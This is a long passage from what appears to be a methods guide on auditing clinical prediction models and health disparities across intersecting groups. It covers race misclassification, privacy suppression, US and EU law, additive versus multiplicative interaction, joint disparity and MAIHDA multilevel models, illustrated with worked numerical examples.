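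Misclassification usually makes a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a model misses 40% of sick Black women and 10% of sick white women. The hospital has recorded 100 sick patients as Black women, but 20 of them are white. It has recorded 200 as white women, but 10 of them are Black. If the misrecorded patients are missed at the same rate as others in their true group, an audit using these records will find miss rates of 34% and 11.5%, a gap of 22.5 percentage points instead of 30.

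| Recorded as | Who they are | Missed | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women (100) | 80 Black, 20 white | 32 + 2 = 34 | 34% |
| White women (200) | 190 white, 10 Black | 19 + 4 = 23 | 11.5% |

The true gap is 30 percentage points, and the audit reports 22.5. The arithmetic assumes that the model does equally well whether or not a patient's race was recorded correctly. If staff guess race mainly for patients who arrive too ill to answer, and the model does badly on such patients, the audit could either overstate or understate the gap.

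Missing entries raise the same concern. An auditor who deletes every record with no race entered may remove emergency arrivals, including some of the cases where the model fails worst. It is safer to keep "unknown" as a separate group and report its error rate beside the others.

Hospitals also record race and ethnicity differently. American records have often held race in one field and Hispanic ethnicity in another, while some databases merge the two so that "Hispanic" overrides race. A Black Hispanic woman counts as Black in the first kind of dataset and Hispanic in the second, so the category "Black women" covers different people in each. In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget revised the federal standard to a single question on race and ethnicity that lets people choose several answers. Older records keep the old format, so an auditor who combines years needs a written rule for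 converting one format into the other.

Many health records have one field for sex and none for gender identity, and few contain a patient's income. Auditors often substitute insurance type or the average income of the patient's neighbourhood for the patient's own income. With the neighbourhood average, a surgeon and a cleaner who live on the same street are recorded as having the same income, so this method tends to understate differences between rich and poor patients.

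According to Alluhaibi's review of 87 publications, studies often give incomplete information about where their demographic data came from and how large the subgroups were. The review excluded 92 of the 250 reports assessed in full because they gave no results by demographic or similar group. One person did the initial screening and extracted the data, but that person's mistakes are unlikely to explain so many exclusions.

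### Small cells and privacy rules

Even when the data are good, privacy rules may prevent an auditor from publishing them. A table that shows one 85-year-old Native American woman with HIV in a small town may identify her. Data holders therefore hide small counts, a practice called *cell suppression*. The US agency that runs Medicare doesn't allow researchers who use its data to publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figure that would let a reader work one out.

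The example from the first section, in which a model missed 8 of 20 sick Black women, shows why the second part of that policy matters. If the auditor hid only the 8, a reader could still find it by subtracting the 12 detected cases from the total, or by applying a published miss rate of 40% to the total. The auditor also has to hide the 12 and either the rate or the total, and perhaps a figure in another row if the table gives a total for all women.

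Suppression affects combined groups most because they are the smallest. A report can satisfy the privacy rule and show results by race and by sex but leave blank every cell that combines the two, so the reader has only a single-axis analysis. Auditors can pool several years of data or use wider age bands, but pooling hides changes over time and wider bands hide differences by age. The rule limits what the auditor publishes, so a hospital's own safety staff may still be able to see the full table. The published version should label each suppressed cell, because a reader may take a blank to mean that no problem exists.

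American privacy rules also limit the age data available on the oldest patients. Under one common method of removing identities from health records, the data holder puts all ages of 90 and above into a single category. An audit based on such data can't separate 91-year-old women from 101-year-old women.

### The objection that groups are not power

Critics argue that choosing categories at all misses the point of the theory. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong examines AI research that defines fairness as similar results across combined groups. She objects that this research studies the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, and neglects the intersection of oppressions, such as racism and sexism. She also argues that, because of the regress described in the first section, researchers must either keep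 splitting groups without end or stop at an arbitrary point and leave some groups unprotected.

Kong also distinguishes a weak sense of fairness from a strong one. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss appointments, and the model is equally accurate for every combined group. The clinic double-books the patients most likely to be absent. Poorer patients, who have less control over their working hours and transport, wait longest when they do arrive. An audit of error rates would not detect this harm, because it comes from how the clinic uses correct predictions. A fairer clinic might use the same predictions to offer transport.

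The pattern Kong describes appears to be common. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that discussed intersectionality and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced it to improving fairness measures across demographic subgroups. Few of the papers discussed their social context, and those that mentioned power mostly considered it only within the process of building AI. "Matrix of domination" is Collins's term, and her four domains of power extend well beyond that process.

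Lett and La Cava (2023), in *Translating intersectionality to fair machine learning in health sciences*, share much of this criticism. They want researchers to judge a model by whether it makes health outcomes more equal, and to treat performance measures as only one part of the work. But they still see a use for the categories, because hospital records contain no measure of how much racism or sexism a patient has faced, and recorded race and gender can serve as imperfect proxies for it.

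The proxy works less well the more exposure varies within the category. A Black woman who is a doctor at the hospital and a Black woman who arrives by ambulance without insurance have the same code in the record but may receive very different treatment. If the auditor can measure the treatment itself, such as hours waited or whether an interpreter came, that measure is more useful than the category for explaining a gap, though the auditor still needs the categories to find the gap.

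Kong's dilemma matters less for an audit than for a definition of fairness, because an auditor can publish the reasons for choosing certain groups and add another when a complaint or case review points to it. The objection does rule out concluding that a model must be fair to the people it affects because its error rates are equal.

### The Canadian checklist

Blair and colleagues developed a checklist, SIITHIA, that gives researchers a practical way to consider power. They reviewed 34 quantitative studies of health inequality that set out to use intersectionality, and drew from them more than 35 practices for a study's rationale, analysis and interpretation. They concluded that neither splitting results by group nor testing for interactions is enough by itself.

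The checklist is based on eight principles from an earlier framework for analysing policy. The questions below apply these principles to an audit of a sepsis score but do not use the checklist's wording.

| Principle | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Intersecting categories | Which combinations might the score serve badly, and why those? |
| Multi-level analysis | Do misses vary with the hospital and neighbourhood as well as the patient? |
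| Power | Which hospital policies or habits could produce a gap? |
| Reflexivity (examining one's own position and assumptions) | Who chose the categories, and whom might they have overlooked? |
| Time and space | Would the result hold in another year or another city? |
| Diverse knowledges | Did patients from these groups help to choose the questions and interpret the results? |
| Social justice | What will the hospital change if the audit finds a gap? |
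| Equity | Which patients have the greatest need, and will the change reach them? |

An auditor can answer the first two questions from data, but the others require talking to staff and patients. The Scottish Government warns that public involvement can become tokenistic when researchers keep all the power, so it helps to consult patients before fixing the list of groups.

Blair and colleagues call the practices "promising" rather than standard or best. Their review collected what researchers had done and did not test whether the practices lead to better findings. The checklist is most useful during planning, when auditors can still change the audit if they can't answer one of the questions.

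### What American law requires

No federal rule in the United States requires a hospital or developer to calculate a clinical model's error rates for combined groups. The closest is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Its regulations, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), ban discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability, "or any combination thereof".

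The last phrase dates from 2024. The National Health Law Program, which campaigns for access to health care, writes in *Section 1557 Final Rule Explicitly Addresses Intersectional Discrimination for the First Time* that the law already covered combined discrimination and the new wording made this explicit. It gives the example of an older Black woman, who would once have had to bring a race claim under one statute and an age claim under another. She would have had no sex claim, because the sex discrimination statute applied only to education. Crenshaw had criticised courts for separating claims in much the same way.

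A separate provision, § 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. It bans discrimination through these tools on the same six grounds but omits the phrase about combinations. The general ban still applies, so a hospital probably can't defend discrimination against Black women by pointing to the omission.

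Since May 2025, the provision has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Neither requirement mentions error rates. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in a letter on AI that the rule does not prescribe how hospitals must identify the risk, so a hospital could plausibly comply without calculating a miss rate for Black women.

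The duties also depend on a model's inputs. A program that receives only an X-ray has no input labelled "race", so the duty to identify tools probably doesn't cover it, although Alluhaibi cites evidence that such models can pick up demographic information from the images. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how more medical specialties are abandoning tools that use race. A tool that drops race as an input may fall outside these duties and still miss more disease in some groups than in others.

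In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi narrowed the protection by striking down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those parts and confirms that the rest remains in force. The list does not include the provision on decision support tools.

Then in July 2026 HHS ended liability under Title VI, the statute on race, color and national origin, for "disparate impact", which means harming one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. According to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, HHS issued the rule without inviting public comment. The specific prohibitions on race in Section 1557's regulations are taken from the Title VI rules, so the change probably weakens race claims there too. Showing that a model misses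 more Black patients may no longer establish a violation without evidence of intent. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as part of that evidence, so an audit keeps some legal weight. The July rule did not cover sex, age or disability, and it is unclear how it affects a claim that combines race with one of these.

Hospitals will soon have less information from developers as well. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 items of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's intended population, training data, known risks and performance. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that federal officials finalised a rule in October 2026 that eliminates this "model card" requirement.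 Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. The draft is labelled "Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA had placed the final version on the second of its two lists of planned guidance. Finalising it would not create a legal duty to test combined groups, because FDA guidance of this kind only makes recommendations.

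### Europe, and a precedent from hiring

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed requirements for data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, and to examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act counts AI in most medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Article 10 refers to "persons or groups of persons" but does not list which groups to test or mention combinations of groups, so a developer could check women and ethnic minorities separately and argue that this was enough.

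The Act also permits developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. This helps only where the data exist, and French hospitals generally don't record patients' ethnicity. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet bind medical device makers in late 2026. The original timetable applied them to devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

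Outside medicine, New York City does require results for combined groups. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law requiring employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent audit that compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. The city's rule shows that a regulator can write such a requirement in a few lines. However, the auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the results can omit the smallest groups.

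A hospital can also impose the requirement itself when it buys a model. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) provides a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses, and discusses how well this approach works as federal requirements narrow. The paper focuses on bias against Black patients, for which the evidence is most extensive. A hospital that wanted results for older Black women, or for Hispanic patients who need interpreters, would have to name those groups in the contract and make sure it could identify them in its own records.

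## Comparing combined groups on the right scale

Once a hospital can identify the groups in its records, researchers can start comparing them by counting. Suppose they trace 4,000 patients who had the same disease, 1,000 from each of four groups, and check whether a doctor missed it at the first visit. The arithmetic would be the same if an AI model had missed it.

| Risk of a missed diagnosis | Men | Women |
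|---|---|---|
| White patients | 10% | 20% |
| Black patients | 15% | 30% |

This is a *cross-tabulation*, or cross-classification, which gives one rate for each combined group. It requires no assumption about how race and gender combine. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, favour printing the actual risks like this when the study design allows it, because readers can calculate every other measure from them. But a simple table can't account for other variables, and most researchers also use regression, which fits an equation relating the outcome to the patients' characteristics. Of the 681 applied papers that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, only 92 used descriptive statistics alone.

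### From the table to a regression

The regression closest to the table uses one variable that codes every combined group. The analyst picks a reference group, here white men, and estimates how much each other group differs from it. The differences are 10 percentage points for white women, 5 for Black men and 20 for Black women.

The choice of reference group is partly a matter of values. *The Unheeded Layers of Health Inequity* criticises defaulting to white people, which treats them as the norm and affects the size of the estimates for everyone else. Black women have a risk ratio of 3 when white men are the reference, and white men have a risk ratio of 0.33 when Black women are. The four risks are the same either way, which is another reason to report them.

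In *stratified regression*, the analyst fits a separate model for each value of one category, such as one for women and one for men. Here both models give a risk ratio of 1.5 for Black patients compared with white patients. A reader who sees only those two ratios can't tell that women have twice the risk of men, or whether white women have a higher risk than Black men. VanderWeele and Knol recommend a single reference group for all the combinations because separate reference groups hide this information.

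Readers can also misinterpret stratified results by comparing only which differences are statistically significant. Suppose the study had only 200 patients in each group and found the same risks. The 10-point racial difference among women would be statistically significant (p = 0.02), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The 5-point difference among men would not be (p = 0.13). But a direct test comparing these two differences would give p = 0.36, so the data would not support the conclusion that race matters only for women.

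The fourth method makes this direct test part of the model by including an *interaction term*:

risk = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × Black + b₃ × (woman × Black)

The variable "Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the variable "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients. Their product is 1 only for Black women.

| Group | Risk in the model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| White men | b₀ | 10% |
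| White women | b₀ + b₁ | 10 + 10 = 20% |
| Black men | b₀ + b₂ | 10 + 5 = 15% |
| Black women | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ | 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 30% |

The coefficient b₁ is the gender gap among white patients only, although readers often take it for the overall gap. Among Black patients the gap is b₁ + b₃, or 15 points. The model has four coefficients for four risks, so it reproduces the table exactly, as does the single variable for combined groups. The interaction term also directly estimates how far Black women's risk departs from the sum.

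### How a main-effects model assumes the answer

A main-effects model leaves out b₃, so it has only one coefficient for gender and the gender gap must be the same for Black and white patients, regardless of the data. Fitted to the 4,000 patients, it estimates a gap of 12.5 points for both groups, although the real gap is 15 points for Black patients and 10 for white patients. It estimates Black women's risk at 28.75% instead of 30% and white men's at 8.75% instead of 10%.

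The error is larger for small groups. If the study had only 100 Black women and 1,000 patients in each other group, the model would estimate Black women's risk at about 26%. The other groups would largely determine the fit, and their estimates would each be off by less than half a percentage point.

Researchers have disagreed about whether main-effects models belong in intersectional work. Else-Quest and Hyde (2016), in *Intersectionality in Quantitative Psychological Research*, included both multiple main effects and interactions among the techniques they described, and insisted that no technique was sufficient without attention to power. Bowleg and Bauer replied that main-effects models violate the premise that social positions shape experience jointly. Bauer and colleagues agree with that reply but mention an exception, raised by other researchers, for cases where existing evidence might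 justify the assumption behind these models.

Main effects also have a practical argument in their favor. A full interaction model has as many coefficients as there are combined groups, and small samples can't support many coefficients. In *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022) simulated data on 192 combined groups, so that they knew the true rate in each, and checked how closely various methods recovered those rates. With 2,000 people, about ten per group on average, the full interaction model produced a usable result in only 16.7% of runs in the worst scenario. That rose to 83% with 5,000 people and 100% with 50,000.

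In the smaller samples, main-effects regression estimated the groups' rates more accurately than cross-tabulation or the full interaction model, even though its assumption was false. In the larger samples, the two more flexible methods were more accurate. A main-effects model can therefore be a reasonable way to get stable estimates from sparse data, but it cannot show that race and gender combine by simple addition, because it assumes that they do.

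### Why one dataset gives three answers

In the example, Black women's risk is 5 points higher than the sum of the separate differences. Whether that counts as an interaction depends on what the analyst would expect without one. Analysts commonly form that expectation in three ways.

| Scale | Expected risk for Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | 10 + 10 + 5 = 25% | 5 points above expectation |
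| Risk ratios | 10% × 2 × 1.5 = 30% | Ratio of 1, so none |
| Odds ratios | About 28.4% | Ratio of about 1.08 |

The first row is *additive-scale interaction*, and the other two are *multiplicative-scale interaction*. The third row comes from logistic regression, the most common type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which works with odds. The odds of a missed diagnosis are the chance that the doctor misses the condition divided by the chance that the doctor catches it. White men's odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. White women's odds are 2.25 times as high, Black men's 1.59 times and Black women's 3.86 times. Multiplying 2.25 by 1.59 gives about 3.57, and 3.86 divided by 3.57 is 1.08.

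All of these calculations are correct. Each starts from Black men's 15% risk and estimates Black women's risk by assuming that being a woman has the same effect as it does among white patients. White women's risk is 20%, which is 10 points higher than white men's 10% and also twice as high. Adding 10 points to 15% gives 25%, but doubling it gives 30%. The two methods would give the same result only if Black men's risk were also 10%.

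VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors are related to the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the first two scales. Readers therefore learn very little from a paper that reports "an interaction between race and gender" without naming the scale.

The additive and multiplicative scales can give opposite results. VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The risk with both is about 3 percentage points higher than expected if the separate effects added, but only 0.78 times what would be expected if they multiplied.

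Whether risk ratios show an interaction also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. In the example, doctors caught the disease in 90% of white men, 80% of white women, 85% of Black men and 70% of Black women. Multiplying the ratios predicts 75.6% for Black women, so counting successes shows an interaction where counting failures showed none. On the additive scale, the 5-point interaction only changes sign. *Willingness to Use Digital Health Screening and Tracking Tools for Public Health*, a study of gender and sexual orientation, recommends coding the outcome as the harm so that a positive number always means a disadvantage.

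Holman and Walker describe an interaction term in a linear model as a test for "multiplicative" effects, because the term multiplies two variables. Epidemiologists would call this interaction on the additive scale. Readers who see the word "multiplicative" should therefore check which kind of regression produced the result.

For some patterns, the choice of scale does not affect the main finding. In the first section's four-group example, a model missed more Black women than white women but fewer Black men than white men. The racial gap reverses between women and men, and this kind of reversal appears on every scale.

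### Why the additive scale counts people

Suppose a hospital can afford a second doctor's opinion for 1,000 Black patients with the disease, and that this would lower their risk of a missed diagnosis to that of white patients of the same gender. Offering it to women would reduce their risk from 30% to 20% and prevent 100 missed diagnoses. Offering it to men would reduce their risk from 15% to 10% and prevent 50. The risk ratio between Black and white patients is 1.5 for both genders, so it can't be used to choose between the two options. The risk differences of 10 and 5 percentage points show that the programme would help twice as many patients if the hospital offered it to women.

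Ratios can mislead readers about which group benefits more from a treatment. In a variation on an example from VanderWeele and Knol, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second.

They also describe a real case. Contraceptive pills multiply the risk of a blood clot by about the same factor whether or not a woman carries the factor V Leiden mutation. Carriers start with about seven times the risk, so the same ratio means many more clots among them. A doctor who looked only at the ratio could wrongly conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when prescribing. Blair and colleagues also consider the additive scale the most relevant to public health, because it shows when the burden of disease depends on two factors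 occurring in the same person.

One argument for using ratios is that they may be more stable from one population to another. VanderWeele and Knol cite a comparison of 125 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The results within a meta-analysis differed significantly from one another in 47% of cases when expressed as risk differences and in 35% when expressed as odds ratios. Differences in statistical power may explain part of this gap. VanderWeele and Knol advise reporting both scales, and there seems to be little reason not to, since the extra work is small.

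### Getting the additive scale from ratios

Sometimes an analyst has only ratios. This is common in case-control studies, which recruit people with and without a disease separately and so can't measure how common it is. The *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI, recovers the additive scale from the three risk ratios. The formula takes the ratio for the group with both characteristics, subtracts the other two ratios and adds 1:

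RERI = 3 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5

A value above zero means the combined group's risk is higher than the sum predicts. The value is measured in multiples of the reference group's risk, so 0.5 here means half of 10%, the same 5 percentage points as before.

The RERI is measured in multiples of the reference risk, so comparing its size between populations can mislead. Its sign is reliable, but its size means little without the reference risk. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, the excess is 2 percentage points in both men and women, yet the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, only because the women's reference risk is half the men's.

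Analysts often put odds ratios into the formula instead of risk ratios. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) accept this when the outcome is rare enough for the two to be nearly equal. A common rule of thumb is that the risk should be below 10% in every combined group, and the example doesn't meet it. Its odds ratios give 3.86 − 2.25 − 1.59 + 1, or about 1.02, which is twice the correct value. When data on actual risks are available, it is simpler to use the linear model above, because its interaction term is already on the additive scale. Whitcomb and Naimi note that standard software can fit this model, although the fitting sometimes fails.

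### What researchers report

Few researchers take these steps. Bauer and colleagues found 196 papers that used regression with interaction terms. In 73, the model was linear, so the interaction term was automatically on the additive scale. The other 123 used logistic regression or another model that works on a log scale, where the interaction term is multiplicative. Only 9 of those 123 reported interaction on the additive scale, 6 of them alongside the multiplicative result. 112 reported only the multiplicative result, and 2 did not make the scale clear.

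Studies outside intersectional research also rarely report interaction on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a random sample of 75 studies from five leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% assessed some kind of interaction but only one study reported an additive measure. They attribute this to convenience. Logistic regression keeps predicted risks between 0 and 100%, so it runs reliably with many variables, and the software reports the multiplicative result by default. *An investigation of quantitative methods for assessing intersectionality in health research* reviewed 153 papers published up to December 2019. It also found that most used an interaction term, and it advised researchers to choose the additive scale.

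The default can change a study's conclusion. With the 4,000 patients in the example, a linear model estimates the excess at 5 percentage points, which is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.2 to 9.8. A logistic model of the same patients gives an interaction of 1.08, which is far from significant, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.52. Someone who ran only the logistic model could report "no interaction between race and gender", even though the data show 50 more missed diagnoses per 1,000 Black women than adding the separate effects of race and gender predicts.

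### The joint disparity

An interaction describes only part of a combined group's disadvantage. In *Disparities at the intersection of marginalized groups* (2016), Jackson, Williams and VanderWeele proposed starting with the whole disadvantage, the *joint disparity*, which is the difference between the group with both disadvantages and the group with neither. *Intersectional equity in health care* applies the method to gender and education in northern Sweden and sets out the parts of the joint disparity. In the missed-diagnosis example, those parts are as follows.

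| Part | Comparison | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Referent gender disparity | White women with white men | 10 |
| Referent race disparity | Black men with white men | 5 |
| Excess intersectional disparity | What remains | 5 |
| Joint disparity | Black women with white men | 20 |

The parts are the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ from the interaction model. Listing them separately makes it harder to mistake the excess for the whole disparity, since three-quarters of the gap here would exist without any excess. The table describes the gap but does not explain it, so the 5 points are not an estimate of how much harm racism and sexism cause in combination.

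The excess can be negative even when the joint disparity is large. In the American wage figures from the first section, the joint disparity was 36 points and the excess was about −11.

*When social identities intersect* reports a similar pattern for stunting, or low height for age, among children in India. It compares Muslim children from Scheduled Castes, among the most disadvantaged in the caste system, with Hindu children from forward castes. The joint disparity was 0.17 on a relative-risk scale on which zero means no disparity. Being Muslim alone accounted for 0.16, belonging to a Scheduled Caste alone for 0.17, and the excess, or interaction, for −0.16. Children with both disadvantages had about the same risk of stunting as children with only one. Reporting only the negative interaction might lead readers to think that the combination protected the children.

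The group with the largest excess is not always the worst off. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* used 2020 census data on 10.7 million people to study who lacked social security coverage. Among indigenous women with a disability, 19.8% had no coverage, compared with an expected 18.2% (an excess of 1.6 percentage points). Indigenous men with a disability had a smaller excess (0.6 percentage points), but more of them lacked coverage (22.1%). A government deciding whom to enrol first would need to know the rates as well as the excesses.

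### Reading an interaction that is not significant

Doctors can treat the groups differently even when the excess is zero. If Black women's risk in the example were 25%, it would equal the sum and the interaction term would be zero, but doctors would still miss the disease in Black women two and a half times as often as in white men.

A non-significant result does not establish that the excess is zero. With 100 patients per group and the same risks as before, the estimated excess is still 5 points, but its confidence interval runs from about −10 to 20, so the data are compatible with a large excess, no excess or a large shortfall. The joint disparity can be estimated more precisely because it involves two groups instead of four. Its interval runs from about 9 to 31 points, so the same study can establish a serious gap without showing how much of it is due to the excess.

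The result does not refute intersectionality either, because the framework makes no prediction that the result could contradict. Holman and Walker report that differences in health between combined groups are typically large and that most of this variation is additive. An analyst who looked only for significant interactions would dismiss much of the inequality that the framework is meant to describe.

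### When adjustment hides the disparity

Regression makes it easy to add other variables, and Bauer and colleagues found that researchers often did so without explaining why. Suppose doctors order a blood test at the first visit for only some patients. They miss the disease in 5% of patients who have the test and 45% of those who don't, whatever their race or gender. They don't order it for 12.5% of white men, 37.5% of white women, 25% of Black men and 62.5% of Black women. These figures produce exactly the four risks in the example.

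A regression that adjusts for the test compares tested patients with other tested patients, and untested patients with other untested patients. All differences between the groups disappear, so the joint disparity and its excess both fall to zero. Doctors still miss the disease in 30% of Black women, so an analyst measuring the disparity should report the unadjusted figures first, as with the badly equipped hospital in the second section.

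Age is less clear-cut. If the Black women in a study are much older than the white men, a reader may want to know how much of the gap would remain at equal ages. The analyst can show the gap with and without adjustment for age, or treat age as another category and give the risks for each age band.

Which variables need adjustment also depends on what the hospital intends to change. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a trial that randomly assigned homeless adults to a housing programme intended to reduce hospital stays. If the programme worked better for people with part-time jobs, the organisers could use that result to decide whom to enrol, without adjusting for other differences between employed and unemployed people. They could not conclude that finding people jobs would make the programme work better, because employment might only be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, a randomised trial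 of second opinions could show that Black women benefit most without showing which of their circumstances is responsible.

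## Estimating outcomes for many small groups with multilevel models

Crossing sex, race, education, income and age can easily produce several hundred combined groups, many with too few people for a regression with every interaction term. Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA) is a method for this situation. It treats each combined group as a unit, called a *stratum*, and places people inside strata much as education researchers place pupils inside schools.

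The epidemiologist Juan Merlo introduced the name "multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity" for research on neighbourhoods and similar places, and the sociologist Clare Evans proposed the version for combined social groups in 2015. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) is the standard guide and uses simulated blood sugar data so that readers can repeat every step.

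### Building the strata

The simulated data describe 33,000 people. Crossing two sexes, three racial or ethnic groups, four levels of education, four of income and four age bands gives 384 strata. Each person gets a code for their stratum, such as 23342 for Hispanic women aged 30 to 44 with some college education and a high income.

The analyst then counts the people in each stratum. In the tutorial, 311 strata had at least 20 people and 37 had fewer than 10. Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the smallest strata all belong to one minority, because the method will produce more conservative estimates for that minority than for other groups.

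Researchers have not agreed on a minimum stratum size. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, cites suggestions ranging from about 5 people to 50. Humbert also analysed a survey of gender-based violence among more than 42,000 people at European research organisations, building strata from eight characteristics in 255 different ways. The number of strata had no significant relationship with the share of variation that lay between strata. Crossing all eight characteristics gave 5,760 possible strata, of which 1,127 contained anyone, and 39% of those contained a single person.

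Adding categories does not seem to inflate that share, but it can leave most combinations empty. *Sources of inequality in “living well” with dementia*, published in January 2026, considered crossing twelve characteristics, which would have produced 153,600 combinations. Only 418 of them contained anyone.

### The first model

The first model includes the strata but no information about what they have in common:

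yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the blood sugar of person i in stratum j, and β₀ is the overall average across strata. The term uⱼ is the distance between the stratum's average and the overall average, and eᵢⱼ is the distance between the person and the stratum's average. The model assumes that both distances follow normal distributions, with variance σ²ᵤ between strata and σ²ₑ within them. The *variance partition coefficient* (VPC) is the share of all variation that lies between strata:

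VPC = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ)

In the tutorial, the variance was 9.33 between strata and 90.26 within them, so the VPC was 9.4% and the other 90.6% of the variation was between people in the same stratum. Evans and colleagues consider 9.4% relatively large, since studies of neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces often find less than 5%. Most MAIHDA studies report VPCs between 1% and 20%, according to *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025).

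### How partial pooling works

The average of ten people can be far from the true average of their stratum by chance alone. MAIHDA therefore combines each stratum's observed average with the overall average, a procedure called *partial pooling* or shrinkage. The weight on the stratum's own data depends on nⱼ, the number of people in it:

weight = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ / nⱼ)

Suppose the variance is 7 between strata and 90 within them, which gives a VPC of 7.2%. For a stratum of 10 people, the weight on its observed average is 7 / (7 + 9), or 44%. For a stratum of 100, it is 7 / (7 + 0.9), or 89%. If the overall average is 40 and both strata have an observed average of 50, the model estimates 44.4 for the small stratum and 48.9 for the large one.

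The small stratum loses more than half of its deviation because the average of ten people has a variance of 9 from chance alone, while the true averages have a variance of only 7 across strata. An observed deviation in a group that small is therefore more likely to come from chance than from a real difference. In the tutorial's data, the averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 before pooling and from 34.2 to 48.1 after.

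Pooling can make the estimate for an unusual small group less accurate. If the ten people do come from a group with an average of 50, the estimate of 44.4 is too low. Analysts accept such errors because pooling reduces the total error across all strata. The same trade-off arises when auditors pool a clinical model's miss rates.

### Adding the main effects

The second model adds the characteristics that define the strata, each with its own separate effect:

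yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + … + βₚxₚⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

In the tutorial, this takes 13 coefficients, whereas a regression with every interaction would need 384. The term uⱼ now measures how far a stratum's average differs from what the main effects predict, so it covers every kind of interaction together.

If the main effects explain most of the differences between strata, the variance between strata falls sharply. The *proportional change in variance* (PCV) measures the fall:

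PCV = (σ²ᵤ in the first model − σ²ᵤ in the second) / σ²ᵤ in the first model

In the tutorial, adding the main effects reduced the between-stratum variance from 9.33 to 0.80 and the VPC to 0.9%. The PCV was 91.4%, meaning that the main effects accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation between strata, and interactions for the rest. Leckie and colleagues report that the PCV is usually between 60% and 95%.

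The PCV can be high even when an interaction matters. In the previous section's example of missed diagnoses, main effects account for about 97% of the variation between the four groups' risks. Anyone who read only that figure might dismiss the 5-point excess among Black women.

The second model pulls each stratum's estimate towards that stratum's main-effects prediction instead of towards the overall average. Suppose that prediction is 46 for the stratum with an observed average of 50, and that the variance between strata has fallen from 7 to 0.7.

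| People in the stratum | Estimate from the first model | Estimate from the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| 100 | 48.9 | 47.8 |
| 1,000 | 49.9 | 49.5 |

For a group of ten people, 46.3 is probably the better estimate, since the main effects are usually a better guide than the overall average. But the model shrinks the observed departure of 4 points to 0.3, so a real interaction in a small group can disappear almost entirely from the estimates. Even with 100 people, less than half of the departure remains.

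Leckie and colleagues reanalysed reading scores from 5,451 German pupils in 40 strata and showed how much the choice of estimate can matter. One stratum consisted of three immigrant boys whose parents had little education but high-status jobs. Their observed average was 362, the first model's estimate was 438 and the second's was 458. The observed average and the second estimate differ by 96 points, nearly one standard deviation, and data from three pupils can't show which of the three figures is closest to the truth.

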